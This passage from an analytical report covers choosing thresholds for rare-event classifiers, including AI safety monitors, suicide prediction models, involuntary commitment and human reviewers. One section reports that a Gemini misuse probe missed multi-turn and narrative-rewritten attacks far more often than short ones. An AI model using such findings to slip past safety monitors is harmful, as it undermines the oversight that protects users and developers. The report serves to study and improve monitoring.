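At a cost ratio of 10,000 the threshold is about 0.0001, so the designer needs to know whether one in 10,000 conversations with that score is dangerous. If reviewers read 30,000 of them and found nothing, the rule of three would show only that the true rate is probably no higher than one in 10,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, they would have to find around 100 dangerous conversations, which means reading a million conversations that score close to the threshold. At two minutes each, that would take more than 33,000 hours. Reviewers' mistakes could also far outnumber the real cases. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as dangerous, a true rate of 0.0001 will look like 0.0011.

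The scores need to be accurate only around the thresholds the designer might use, but uncertainty about costs and base rates turns a single threshold into a range. Flores and colleagues suggest setting bounds on the plausible base rates, requiring calibration across the corresponding range of scores, and comparing classifiers by their average cost within it. If the cost ratio could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000, the thresholds run from 0.001 down to 0.00001. At a threshold of 0.00001, the figure of one million conversations rises to ten million.

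In practice, designers extrapolate from higher scores that they can check, and trust the model behind the extrapolation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small probabilities deserve less trust than larger ones. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If the argument has a chance $u$ of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe is $p_1$ when it is sound and $p_2$ when it is flawed, the full probability is

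$$(1-u)\,p_1+u\,p_2.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Ord and colleagues think that 1 in 1,000 may be too low for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

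Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is extremely low, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower if the estimate is flawed, because practically any other figure is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same argument about the Large Hadron Collider, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that a black hole would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater than that. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both arguments would then have to fail.

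For a classifier, the base rate limits how much hidden risk there can be. In the running example, ten conversations in a million are dangerous. Even if all ten received low scores, the average low-scoring conversation would have a probability of harm of about 0.00001, a tenth of the threshold at a cost ratio of 10,000. So at that ratio, the possibility of model error doesn't justify flagging every low-scoring conversation, though it may well justify flagging particular kinds where errors are likely to cluster, such as conversations in an unusual code. This argument is only as reliable as the base rate, which is an estimate and often comes from the attacks that a classifier found.

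### Capping the miss rate

A designer who can't assign a cost to a miss can instead set a maximum miss rate and minimise false alarms within that limit. This is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians whose theory of hypothesis testing also limits one kind of error and minimises the other. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it when people can't agree on the costs or find it morally unacceptable to weigh them, as in some medical diagnoses.

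Lowering the threshold until the miss rate on labelled examples is just under the cap often leaves the true miss rate above it, because the observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true miss rate under 5%.

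Their own method holds back some of the positives from training and uses those examples' scores to choose the threshold. The most cautious choice is a threshold low enough to catch all $n$ of them. The chance that the true miss rate still exceeds the cap $\alpha$ is then at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the designer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Cap on the miss rate | Held-back positives needed for 95% confidence |
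|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is the rule of three in reverse, and the numbers are minimums. With exactly 299 positives, the lowest score among them determines the threshold, so one odd or mislabelled example can cause many false alarms. Allowing for one missed example raises the minimum to 473. The standard version of the method also keeps half of the positives for training, which doubles the total. In the running example, the company would need a month to collect 299 dangerous conversations, assuming it found every one.

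Rare catastrophes seldom supply that many examples. Tong, Feng and Li applied their method to more than 50 years of data on state-led mass killings, with 60 positives among 6,365 observations. For the best of three classifiers, they suggested capping the share of positives missed at 20%, with 90% confidence, if political scientists would accept a false positive rate of up to 40%. At those two rates, about 2% of warnings would be correct.

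An assumption can replace missing data. Tong, Xia and colleagues discuss a lung cancer data set that has only 31 cases of the rarer type, while a 5% cap requires at least 59. They assume that the measurements follow a bell curve within each class, and calculate the threshold from its shape. This removes the minimum number of cases, but the result depends on the curve's shape among the lowest-scoring positives, which are the cases the classifier misses. There are very few of these to check the assumption against.

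Capping the miss rate implicitly assigns a cost to misses. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) shows that capping an error and assigning it a cost are in many cases two forms of the same problem. If the company in the running example caps the miss rate at 1%, it has to choose setting B over setting A and accept about 21,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch, whether or not anyone there would have agreed to that ratio. Caps on several kinds of error may be impossible to satisfy together, but a single cap on misses can always be met by flagging everything.

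### The weights behind the Gemini thresholds

Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits on the false positive rate for their probes, but found them confusing because results jumped abruptly at the limit. They settled on a weighted average of error rates and chose the threshold that minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on one set of validation prompts and $w_i$ is its weight. Besides the weights of 5 on misses and 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, there is a weight of 2 on false positives among hard benign cases. Hard benign cases are legitimate security requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to check code for vulnerabilities. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by the rarity of attacks and by their wish almost never to flag ordinary users, while an occasional flag on a hard benign case is acceptable.

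The validation data included no hard benign cases, so the weight of 2 affected only the overall test score used to compare classifiers, not the threshold. The threshold depended on the weights of 50 for the false alarm rate on 8,283 ordinary prompts and 5 for the miss rate on 483 short attacks. One more false alarm added 50/8,283 to the weighted sum and one more miss added 5/483, so a miss counted for only 1.7 times as much as a false alarm.

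Attacks are far rarer in real traffic. At a base rate of $b$, the average cost per conversation is

$$b\,C_{FN}\times\text{miss rate}+(1-b)\,C_{FP}\times\text{false positive rate}.$$

For the weights of 5 and 50 to lead to the same threshold as this formula, the cost ratio must be

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}}=\frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

At the running example's assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives the ratio of about 10,000 mentioned earlier. That ratio is inferred, because Kramár and colleagues give neither a base rate for attacks nor a cost ratio. With the same weights, the ratio would be about 100 if one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 if one in a million is.

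Similar arithmetic shows that the weight of 2 on false alarms for security requests can be stricter than it looks. If hard benign cases make up 1% of traffic, a false alarm on one of them counts about four times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, because the weight is spread over so few cases. It counts less only if hard benign cases make up more than about 4% of traffic. A team that wants to set priorities between individual users therefore has to know how common each kind of request is.

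The implied ratio also applies only to short, plainly worded attacks, because the validation data contained no others. At the threshold chosen on that data, the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, but 26% of synthetic attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as narratives. If real attackers mostly use multi-turn or narrative attacks, a different threshold might have had a lower total cost at the same cost ratio.

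### Does an unbounded loss justify flagging everything?

If a miss could end civilisation, no finite cost ratio seems large enough. As $r$ grows without limit, the threshold $1/(1+r)$ falls to zero, which would mean flagging every case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on the risks of AI, defends a related principle for public policy: the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. The essay considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that this principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed that a big enough disaster could result. It answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer doesn't help a classifier's designer, because the probability that any one conversation leads to disaster is tiny.

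When the loss is large but finite, the running example shows how far the argument goes:

| Cost ratio | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about 110 | Flag nothing |
| 110 to 21,000 | Setting A |
| 21,000 to 9.8 million | Setting B |
| Above 9.8 million | Flag everything |

The designer only has to place the cost ratio in the correct row, which is much easier than estimating it. But the last boundary is correct only if setting B misses 1% of attacks. A perfect record on 30 examples just barely rules out a miss rate of 10%, and at that rate flagging everything has a lower expected cost than B once the ratio reaches about 980,000.

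A guess about the size of the loss can also strongly affect the choice, because the expected-cost rule averages the possible losses. With a 90% chance that the cost ratio is 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is a million, the average is about 101,000. The designer should then choose B, even though A would be better at the most likely ratio. Any chance of an infinite loss makes the average infinite.

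But these calculations assume that someone acts on every flag. Suppose the company's reviewers can read 2,000 conversations a day and recognise every dangerous one they read. Under setting A, they read all 1,009 flagged conversations and find nine dangerous ones a day. Under setting B, the system flags about 20,000, and reviewers who choose at random which to read find about one dangerous conversation a day. If the system flags everything, they find one every 50 days. So setting A is the best of the three, no matter how bad a miss would be.

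The reviewers would do better still by reading the highest-scoring conversations first. Then lowering the threshold makes no difference once there are 2,000 flags a day, and the size of the possible loss matters mainly for deciding how many reviewers to hire. Reading all one million conversations at two minutes each would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days.

Automatic blocking has no such limit, but blocking every conversation amounts to closing the service. A great enough danger might justify that, but the company would then be deciding whether to offer the service at all, and would not need a classifier.

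False positives can do serious harm too, which may keep the cost ratio finite even when the loss is not. A safeguard that stops an engineer from checking code for vulnerabilities could leave a flaw for an attacker to exploit. Let $L$ be the loss from a miss and $c$ the ordinary cost of a false alarm. Suppose that each false alarm also has a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing a loss of the same size $L$. The threshold is then

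$$\frac{c+\varepsilon L}{c+\varepsilon L+L},$$

which approaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or roughly $\varepsilon$, as $L$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the cost ratio can never exceed a million, and setting B remains cheaper than flagging everything. Nobody can measure an $\varepsilon$ that small, but the argument from unbounded loss requires it to be exactly zero.

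## What suicide prediction shows about rare outcomes

Psychiatrists were trying to predict suicide long before AI companies were trying to predict rare catastrophes, and they have seen enough cases to check their predictions. Health services have responded in very different ways to patients flagged as at risk, from a phone call to detention in hospital, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

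### Forty years of false positives

Pokorny (1983), in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, followed 4,800 people admitted to the psychiatric service of a US veterans' hospital. He rated them on a wide range of scales, including most of those earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Many ratings correlated with later suicides, but every attempt to identify which patients would die by suicide failed.

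*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that Pokorny classed 803 of the patients as high risk. Over the next five years, 30 of them died by suicide, as did 37 of the other 3,997. That is a sensitivity of 45%, a false positive rate of 16% and a PPV of 3.7%. Pokorny thought misses were inevitable, because patients hide their plans and their circumstances change. He would have welcomed a test that found only half of the future suicides, provided it had no false positives. He considered prediction unworkable because it meant labelling up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% were.

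More data did not solve the problem. Nielssen and his co-authors describe a follow-up of 1,906 patients with mood disorders in which the prediction model flagged none of the 46 who died. US Army researchers later applied machine learning to detailed records of 53,769 discharges of soldiers from psychiatric hospitals. The 5% ranked as riskiest accounted for just over half of the suicides over the following year, but only 1.3% of that group died by suicide.

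Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed the models available by then and simulated their use in whole health systems. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* reports that most of these models had an overall accuracy of 80% or more, but high accuracy means little for such a rare outcome. The US Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, reports that most of the models had a positive predictive value of about 1% or less for suicide deaths, and that the simulations produced very large numbers of false positives.

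*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of machine learning models. It covers 53 studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and type of study. Specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag, ranged from 91% to 95%, so the false positive rate was 5% to 9%. The PPV was 6% for suicide, 16% to 17% for self-harm and 9% for the two combined.

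For suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45%, the same as Pokorny's, and the false positive rate was 5%, compared with his 16%. The populations and follow-up periods differ too much for the lower false positive rate to prove progress, and Spittal and colleagues judged the new models no better than the questionnaires clinicians already had. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

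These PPVs apply to groups of patients in which the outcome is fairly common. To see what the same models would do elsewhere, Spittal and colleagues used the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A flag multiplies a person's odds of the outcome by this number. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. With a ratio of 10, the PPVs would be:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
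|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the higher figures overstate the models' usefulness, because clinicians mostly need to assess risk over the next few days or weeks. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. At the four-week rate, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a PPV of about 18%.

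Only a far better model would change this. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate that raising a person's estimated risk from 1% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 99. (Starting from the general population's 0.01%, it would be about 10,000.) They also point out that rare outcomes leave researchers with too few cases to learn from. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten cases for every risk factor in the analysis, but one team examined 2,978 factors with 222 cases.

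### How case-control studies inflate PPV

The reported PPVs of some published models are 80% or 90%. Many of these figures come from case-control studies, in which researchers start with people who have already had the outcome and choose a comparison group. They often make the two groups equal in size, which sets the base rate in the sample at 50%.

A case-control study from Turkey, included in the review by Spittal and colleagues, compared 98 people who had attempted suicide with 120 healthy people. Its model had a sensitivity of 78%, a false positive rate of 12.5% and a PPV of 84%. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the PPV would be about 12% among patients with a base rate of 2.1%, the average for self-harm in the review's cohort studies. A cohort study follows a whole group of patients, so its base rate is the real one. Spittal and colleagues applied the cohort studies'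 base rate to the pooled case-control results, which is why the PPV for self-harm was no higher in the case-control studies than in the cohort studies.

Correcting the base rate is not enough if the estimated sensitivity is also too high. For self-harm, the pooled sensitivity was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies. Looser thresholds may explain part of the gap, since the case-control studies also had more false positives. But their AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was also higher (0.93 compared with 0.80). A likely reason is that the case-control comparison was too easy. A model can distinguish people who have just attempted suicide from healthy volunteers without being able to tell which of a clinic's distressed patients will make an attempt.

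The date at which patients' records are cut off can make the task even easier. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes models that used the records of patients who attempted suicide right up to their first attempt, and everyone else's up to an arbitrary date. Clinicians could not use such a model the way its developers tested it, because nobody knows the date of a future attempt.

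### Does a low PPV make a tool useless?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment. The models would class most people who later harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk, and most of those classed as high risk would receive an intensive service that they may not need. The review also finds that the models meet one of 12 standard principles for a medical screening programme and partly meet another.

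Nielssen and his co-authors reach the same conclusion. They argue that because nearly every flagged patient is a false positive, a treatment for flagged patients must be harmless enough to give to all of them. But if a treatment is both effective and harmless, it is hard to justify withholding it from unflagged patients, whose risk is still many times that of the general public.

This dilemma is weaker when treatment is scarce. Suppose that Pokorny's hospital had 100 places on a programme that prevented a fifth of suicides. Giving them to patients flagged as high-risk would prevent about 0.75 deaths over five years, and giving them to other patients would prevent about 0.19. The flag would make each place four times as useful despite a PPV of 3.7%, but it would add nothing if the hospital had a place for everyone.

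Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue more broadly against judging a model by its PPV. The PPV depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the flag is for. If a flag does a patient no harm and leads to help with other benefits, a low PPV may not matter. They also prefer that clinicians see a probability instead of a high-risk or low-risk label. On this view, a prediction of 5% risk was not necessarily wrong if the patient survives, since 95% of such patients should survive. Fazel has a stake in the argument as first author of the papers that introduced two suicide prediction tools, OxMIS and OxSATS.

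The two camps largely agree about the numbers. Both draw on the models in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which were built from the records of US outpatients. Among visits to mental health specialists, those with the top 5% of scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicide deaths over the next 90 days. After these visits, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues cite these results as an example of modest sensitivity and poor positive predictive value. Seyedsalehi and colleagues, in their 2025 review of 167 models, count the Simon models among the five that performed well on new data. The two camps disagree about how good a model has to be, which depends on what happens after it flags a patient.

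### The PPV at which a response pays for itself

Ross and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate a model would have to be for US primary care clinics to use it cost-effectively. Seyedsalehi and Fazel report the results for a model with 95% specificity. One possible response to a high-risk prediction was safety planning, in which a clinician helps the patient write a plan for coping with a crisis, along with follow-up phone calls. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive.

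| Response to a flag | Break-even PPV for attempts | Break-even PPV for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These thresholds are far below what most people would consider accurate. At a PPV of 0.07%, a clinic would call about 1,400 people who were not going to die by suicide for each one who was.

Like a probability threshold, a break-even PPV implies a cost ratio:

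$$\frac{\text{benefit of one true positive}}{\text{cost of one false positive}}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

For attempts, the ratio is about 120 with safety planning and calls and about 60 with therapy. For deaths, the ratios are about 1,400 and 500, respectively. The benefit of responding is much smaller than the value of a life because most responses prevent only a fraction of deaths.

The models by Simon and colleagues would meet all four thresholds, though they would only narrowly meet the one for therapy to prevent deaths. In the general population, the PPV of 0.1% for suicide would be high enough to justify calls but not therapy. These comparisons are rough because the thresholds are for primary care patients and the studies cover different periods.

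Spittal and colleagues discuss the same analysis in terms of sensitivity. At 95% specificity, the calls were cost-effective if the model found at least 17% of cases, and therapy was cost-effective if it found at least 36%. The average cohort model in their review had a sensitivity of about 45%, which would be enough for both. They object that a threshold this strict reaches few people and misses more cases than it finds, including many people who could have benefited.

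That is a good reason not to let a model decide who gets any care at all. It is a weaker reason to reject calling flagged patients in addition to providing everyone's usual care, because the patients the model misses are no worse off than before. They would be worse off if clinicians took the absence of a flag as reassurance, and Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment can be falsely reassuring.

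The economic argument also assumes that the response works. A call that prevents no suicides is a waste of money at any PPV.

### Outreach to veterans: the REACH VET programme

In 2017 the US Veterans Health Administration introduced REACH VET, the country's first clinical programme based on a validated suicide prediction algorithm. A model scores patients' suicide risk every month, and the programme flags the top 0.1% at each facility. In 2021 that was about 6,800 patients a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator then alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and offers extra help such as safety planning.

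A simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any such programme look effective. The model flags people partly because of recent crises, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency visit, and many would have had a calmer few months anyway. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) combined three comparisons to account for this. The researchers measured how outcomes changed from the six months before a flag to the six months after. They did the same for patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They then repeated both measurements for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, by applying the model to old records.

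The table shows the change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, in percentage points.

| | Before the programme | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | −7 | −10 |
| Just below the cut-off | −3 | −4 |
| Difference | −4 | −6 |

The share of flagged patients with an attempt fell by ten percentage points, but the design attributes only two of those points to REACH VET. After McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimate rose to five points, with a 95% confidence interval of three to six. Age and sex hardly differed between the groups, so such a large change is surprising and makes the size of the effect uncertain. Some trends also differed slightly between the groups before anyone received a flag. Clinicians who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would hide part of any benefit. The programme was also associated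 with fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans.

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Of 30,288 flagged patients with cause-of-death data, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of the equivalent group in the earlier period. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the comparison to 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. They again found no association between the program and deaths from suicide or any other cause.

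These results are compatible with a useful effect or no effect. At two years, the estimated suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. Yet a 10% reduction could easily be worthwhile. For every 3,600 people flagged, it would prevent about one death in six months. If the outreach cost $500 a person, that would be $1.8 million per death prevented, well below the $10 million or so at which US economists often value a life. An effect on a rare outcome can therefore justify a programme even when it is too small for a national health system to detect.

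Dent and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the programme helps people who attempt suicide more than those who die by suicide. The people who die are more often male, and they tend to be older, to be in worse physical health and to use more lethal methods.

The strict threshold limits how many deaths REACH VET can prevent. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports a PPV of 0.05% for suicide deaths, and the model failed to flag 98.1% of the patients who died. Even if outreach had saved every flagged patient, it would have prevented only about 2% of those deaths. Lowering the threshold would reach more of these patients but require many more calls for each death the programme might prevent.

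### Detention when physicians would disagree

In Pennsylvania, an emergency physician can order a patient to stay in a psychiatric hospital for up to five days if mental illness makes the patient a danger to themselves or others. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied how these stays affect patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would not. The physicians were not using a prediction model, but lowering a model's threshold would add borderline cases like these.

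Emanuel and colleagues used the records of 16,630 first-time evaluations from 2014 to 2023 in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Physicians hospitalised 78% of these patients. The next available physician usually takes the most urgent case, so chance largely determines which physician a patient sees. Physicians' hospitalisation rates vary widely, from 64% of the people they evaluate at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th.

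If strict and lenient physicians see similar patients, differences in the patients' later outcomes must come from the physicians' decisions about whether to hospitalise them. Out of every 100 patients, a physician at the 95th percentile of hospitalisation rates hospitalises about 29 more than one at the 5th. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in hospitalisation rates gives the average effect of hospitalisation on patients who are judgement calls, meaning that whether they are hospitalised depends on which physician they see. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that these patients make up 43% of those in the study.

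For these patients, hospitalisation roughly doubled the risks it was supposed to reduce. If released, 1.1% would have died by suicide or drug overdose within three months of the evaluation, and 3.3% would have been charged with a violent crime. Hospitalisation added 1.0 percentage point to the first figure and 2.6 percentage points to the second. A simple comparison of hospitalised and released patients showed no significant difference in either outcome, perhaps because physicians choose whom to hospitalise partly on signs that don't appear in the records.

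The most likely explanation is that hospitalisation disrupted patients' lives. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation, or 19% of employed patients' earnings in the quarter before it. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalisation increased outpatient care or improved medication use afterwards, either of which might have made up for the disruption.

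deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts both of the assumptions behind this method: that chance assigns patients to physicians, and that physicians affect outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalise. The evidence for the first is fairly good. Patients' recorded characteristics helped predict whether they were hospitalised, but not whether they saw a strict or lenient physician. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the second directly. They note that a separate team treats patients once they are in hospital, but a lenient physician might also be better at calming people or arranging help. In that case the study would still show that seeing a stricter physician was worse for patients, without showing that hospitalisation was the reason.

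The results come from one county with a high rate of hospitalisation. Physicians there probably became more cautious after 2012, when a man whom staff had considered for another evaluation shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, killing two. In a place where physicians hospitalise fewer people, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit from hospitalisation. The study also does not estimate the effect on patients whom every physician would hospitalise. The researchers said that effects almost certainly vary between programmes, in a reply to a critic on *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post about the study on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

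### One score, several thresholds

The threshold formula can take account of the response to a flag. Let $L$ be the loss if the event happens, $c$ the cost of the response to each person who receives it, and $e$ the share of events that it prevents. Responding to someone with probability $p$ costs $c$ and saves $p\,e\,L$ on average, so it is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{c}{e\,L}.$$

The corresponding cost ratio is $eL/c-1$. All the figures in the following example are invented, including the loss from a death, which is set at 100,000 times the cost of a phone call.

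| Response | Cost, in phone calls | Deaths prevented | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 1 | 10% | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| Course of therapy | 20 | 20% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Detention | 500 | 30% | 1.7% | about 60 |

The value of a life is the same in every row, and detention is the most effective response. Yet its threshold is more than 160 times as high as the phone call's, because detention does much more harm to people who were never going to die by suicide. A hospital that used the phone call's cost ratio for detention would detain someone with a risk of 0.02%, while one that used detention's ratio for phone calls would call almost nobody.

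The Pennsylvania results show how low the cost ratio can be when the response itself is dangerous. Of 1,000 judgement-call patients, about 11 would die by suicide or overdose within three months if released, and about 21 if hospitalised. The assumption most favourable to hospitalisation is that it saves all 11, in which case the 21 deaths are all among the 989 who would have lived if released. Hospitalising one of those 989 then causes about 0.021 deaths on average, while hospitalising one of the 11 prevents one death. The cost ratio is therefore at most about 47, and the threshold is at least 2%.

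Placing a higher value on life would not raise this ratio, because both missed cases and false alarms can lead to deaths. The same is true of AI safeguards whose false alarms can cause disasters, but in suicide prediction the chance of such harm is large enough to estimate, at 1% to 2%. The estimates are imprecise and leave out the violent crimes, lost earnings and loss of liberty, most of which would lower the ratio further.

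The right threshold can also differ between patients. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a clinician might require a higher risk before admitting someone who has good support at home. Nielssen and his co-authors go further and argue that a high risk score alone never justifies detention. They would also require other grounds, such as a patient's inability to recognise the potential benefit of treatment.

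Matching each response to its own threshold requires probabilities that are accurate over a wide range, and few suicide models have been shown to provide them. Developers had checked the calibration of only 15 of the 167 models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed. They had corrected 41 models for class imbalance, a step that inflates the predicted probabilities, and had recalibrated only one of those afterwards. Even the Simon models for suicide deaths, among the best available, overestimated the risk by two to four times for the top 0.5% of scores. A hospital that used the models to decide on its most drastic responses would be relying on those scores.

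### What clinical guidelines advise

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against using prediction tools to assess whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again. Newer suicide prevention guidance from NHS England repeats this advice, and guidelines in Australia and New Zealand are similar. NICE instead recommends that a mental health professional do a psychosocial assessment after every episode of self-harm, covering the person's needs and the reasons for the self-harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind NICE's advice on prediction included only two studies. They add that services with limited resources will assess risk anyway, and that without a model, clinicians have to rely on their judgement alone.

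American guidance is less settled. *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* reports that in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence for or against screening the general population for suicide risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The Veterans Health Administration built its REACH VET programme around a prediction model.

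Clinicians still commonly assess suicide risk in countries that advise against trying to predict suicide. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* attributes this partly to conflicting guidance. In England, for example, treatment plans must include a "risk formulation", which draws on much the same information as the tools that NICE tells clinicians not to use for prediction.

Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm be given an assessment, treatment for the risk factors that can be changed, and proven aftercare. They suggest machine learning could help identify those risk factors in individual patients. This may be easier than predicting suicide, because many of the risk factors are much more common than suicide.

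## How reviewers and labellers shift their standards

When a flag doesn't trigger an automatic response, a person usually has to decide whether the case is harmful. That person also applies a threshold, but nobody sets it explicitly, and it can shift unnoticed. In experiments where targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence in some conditions and less in others, depending largely on whether they learned of their mistakes. A classifier trained on reviewers' verdicts can learn these shifts too.

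### Ability and criterion

Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones and how much evidence the reviewer needs to call a case harmful. The theory assumes that every case makes some impression of harmfulness on the reviewer, and that harmful cases make a stronger impression on average, though the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's ability to discriminate, written $d'$. (Psychologists call this sensitivity, but elsewhere in this report that word means the share of harmful cases caught.) The criterion is the strength of impression above which the reviewer calls a case harmful.

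The best criterion follows from the expected-cost rule. The likelihood ratio of an impression, $LR$, is how many times more often harmful cases produce it than harmless ones do. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this ratio by the base-rate odds, $b/(1-b)$, gives the odds that the case is harmful. Calling the case harmful is the cheaper choice when those odds exceed $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, so the reviewer should require

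$$LR>\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}.$$

The best criterion for flagging a case is higher when harmful cases are rarer and lower when misses are worse relative to false alarms. These effects cancel when a miss is $N$ times as bad as a false alarm and there are $N$ harmless cases for each harmful one. The table gives the best criterion for a reviewer with $d'=2$, assuming the reviewer's impressions of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width.

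| Base rate | Cost ratio | Required likelihood ratio | Harmful cases missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.099 | 1.6% | 56% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all four rows. In the second row they miss nine in ten harmful cases, and they are right to do so if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. So a high miss rate doesn't prove that a reviewer lacks skill, and training them to better tell harmful cases from harmless ones may be the wrong remedy.

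The base rate in the formula is the share of harmful cases among those the reviewer sees. Under setting A in the running example, nine of about 1,009 flagged conversations are dangerous. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the required likelihood ratio is about 0.011, so the reviewer should confirm a flag even when the conversation looks 90 times more typical of harmless conversations than of dangerous ones. But if confirming a flag means banning a user, a wrongful ban may do 100 times as much harm as a needless review. That lowers the cost ratio for the reviewer's decision to 100 and raises the required likelihood ratio to about 1.1.

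### Searchers miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues Horowitz and Kenner reported that people often miss rare things they are searching for. Their volunteers screened simulated airport baggage. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

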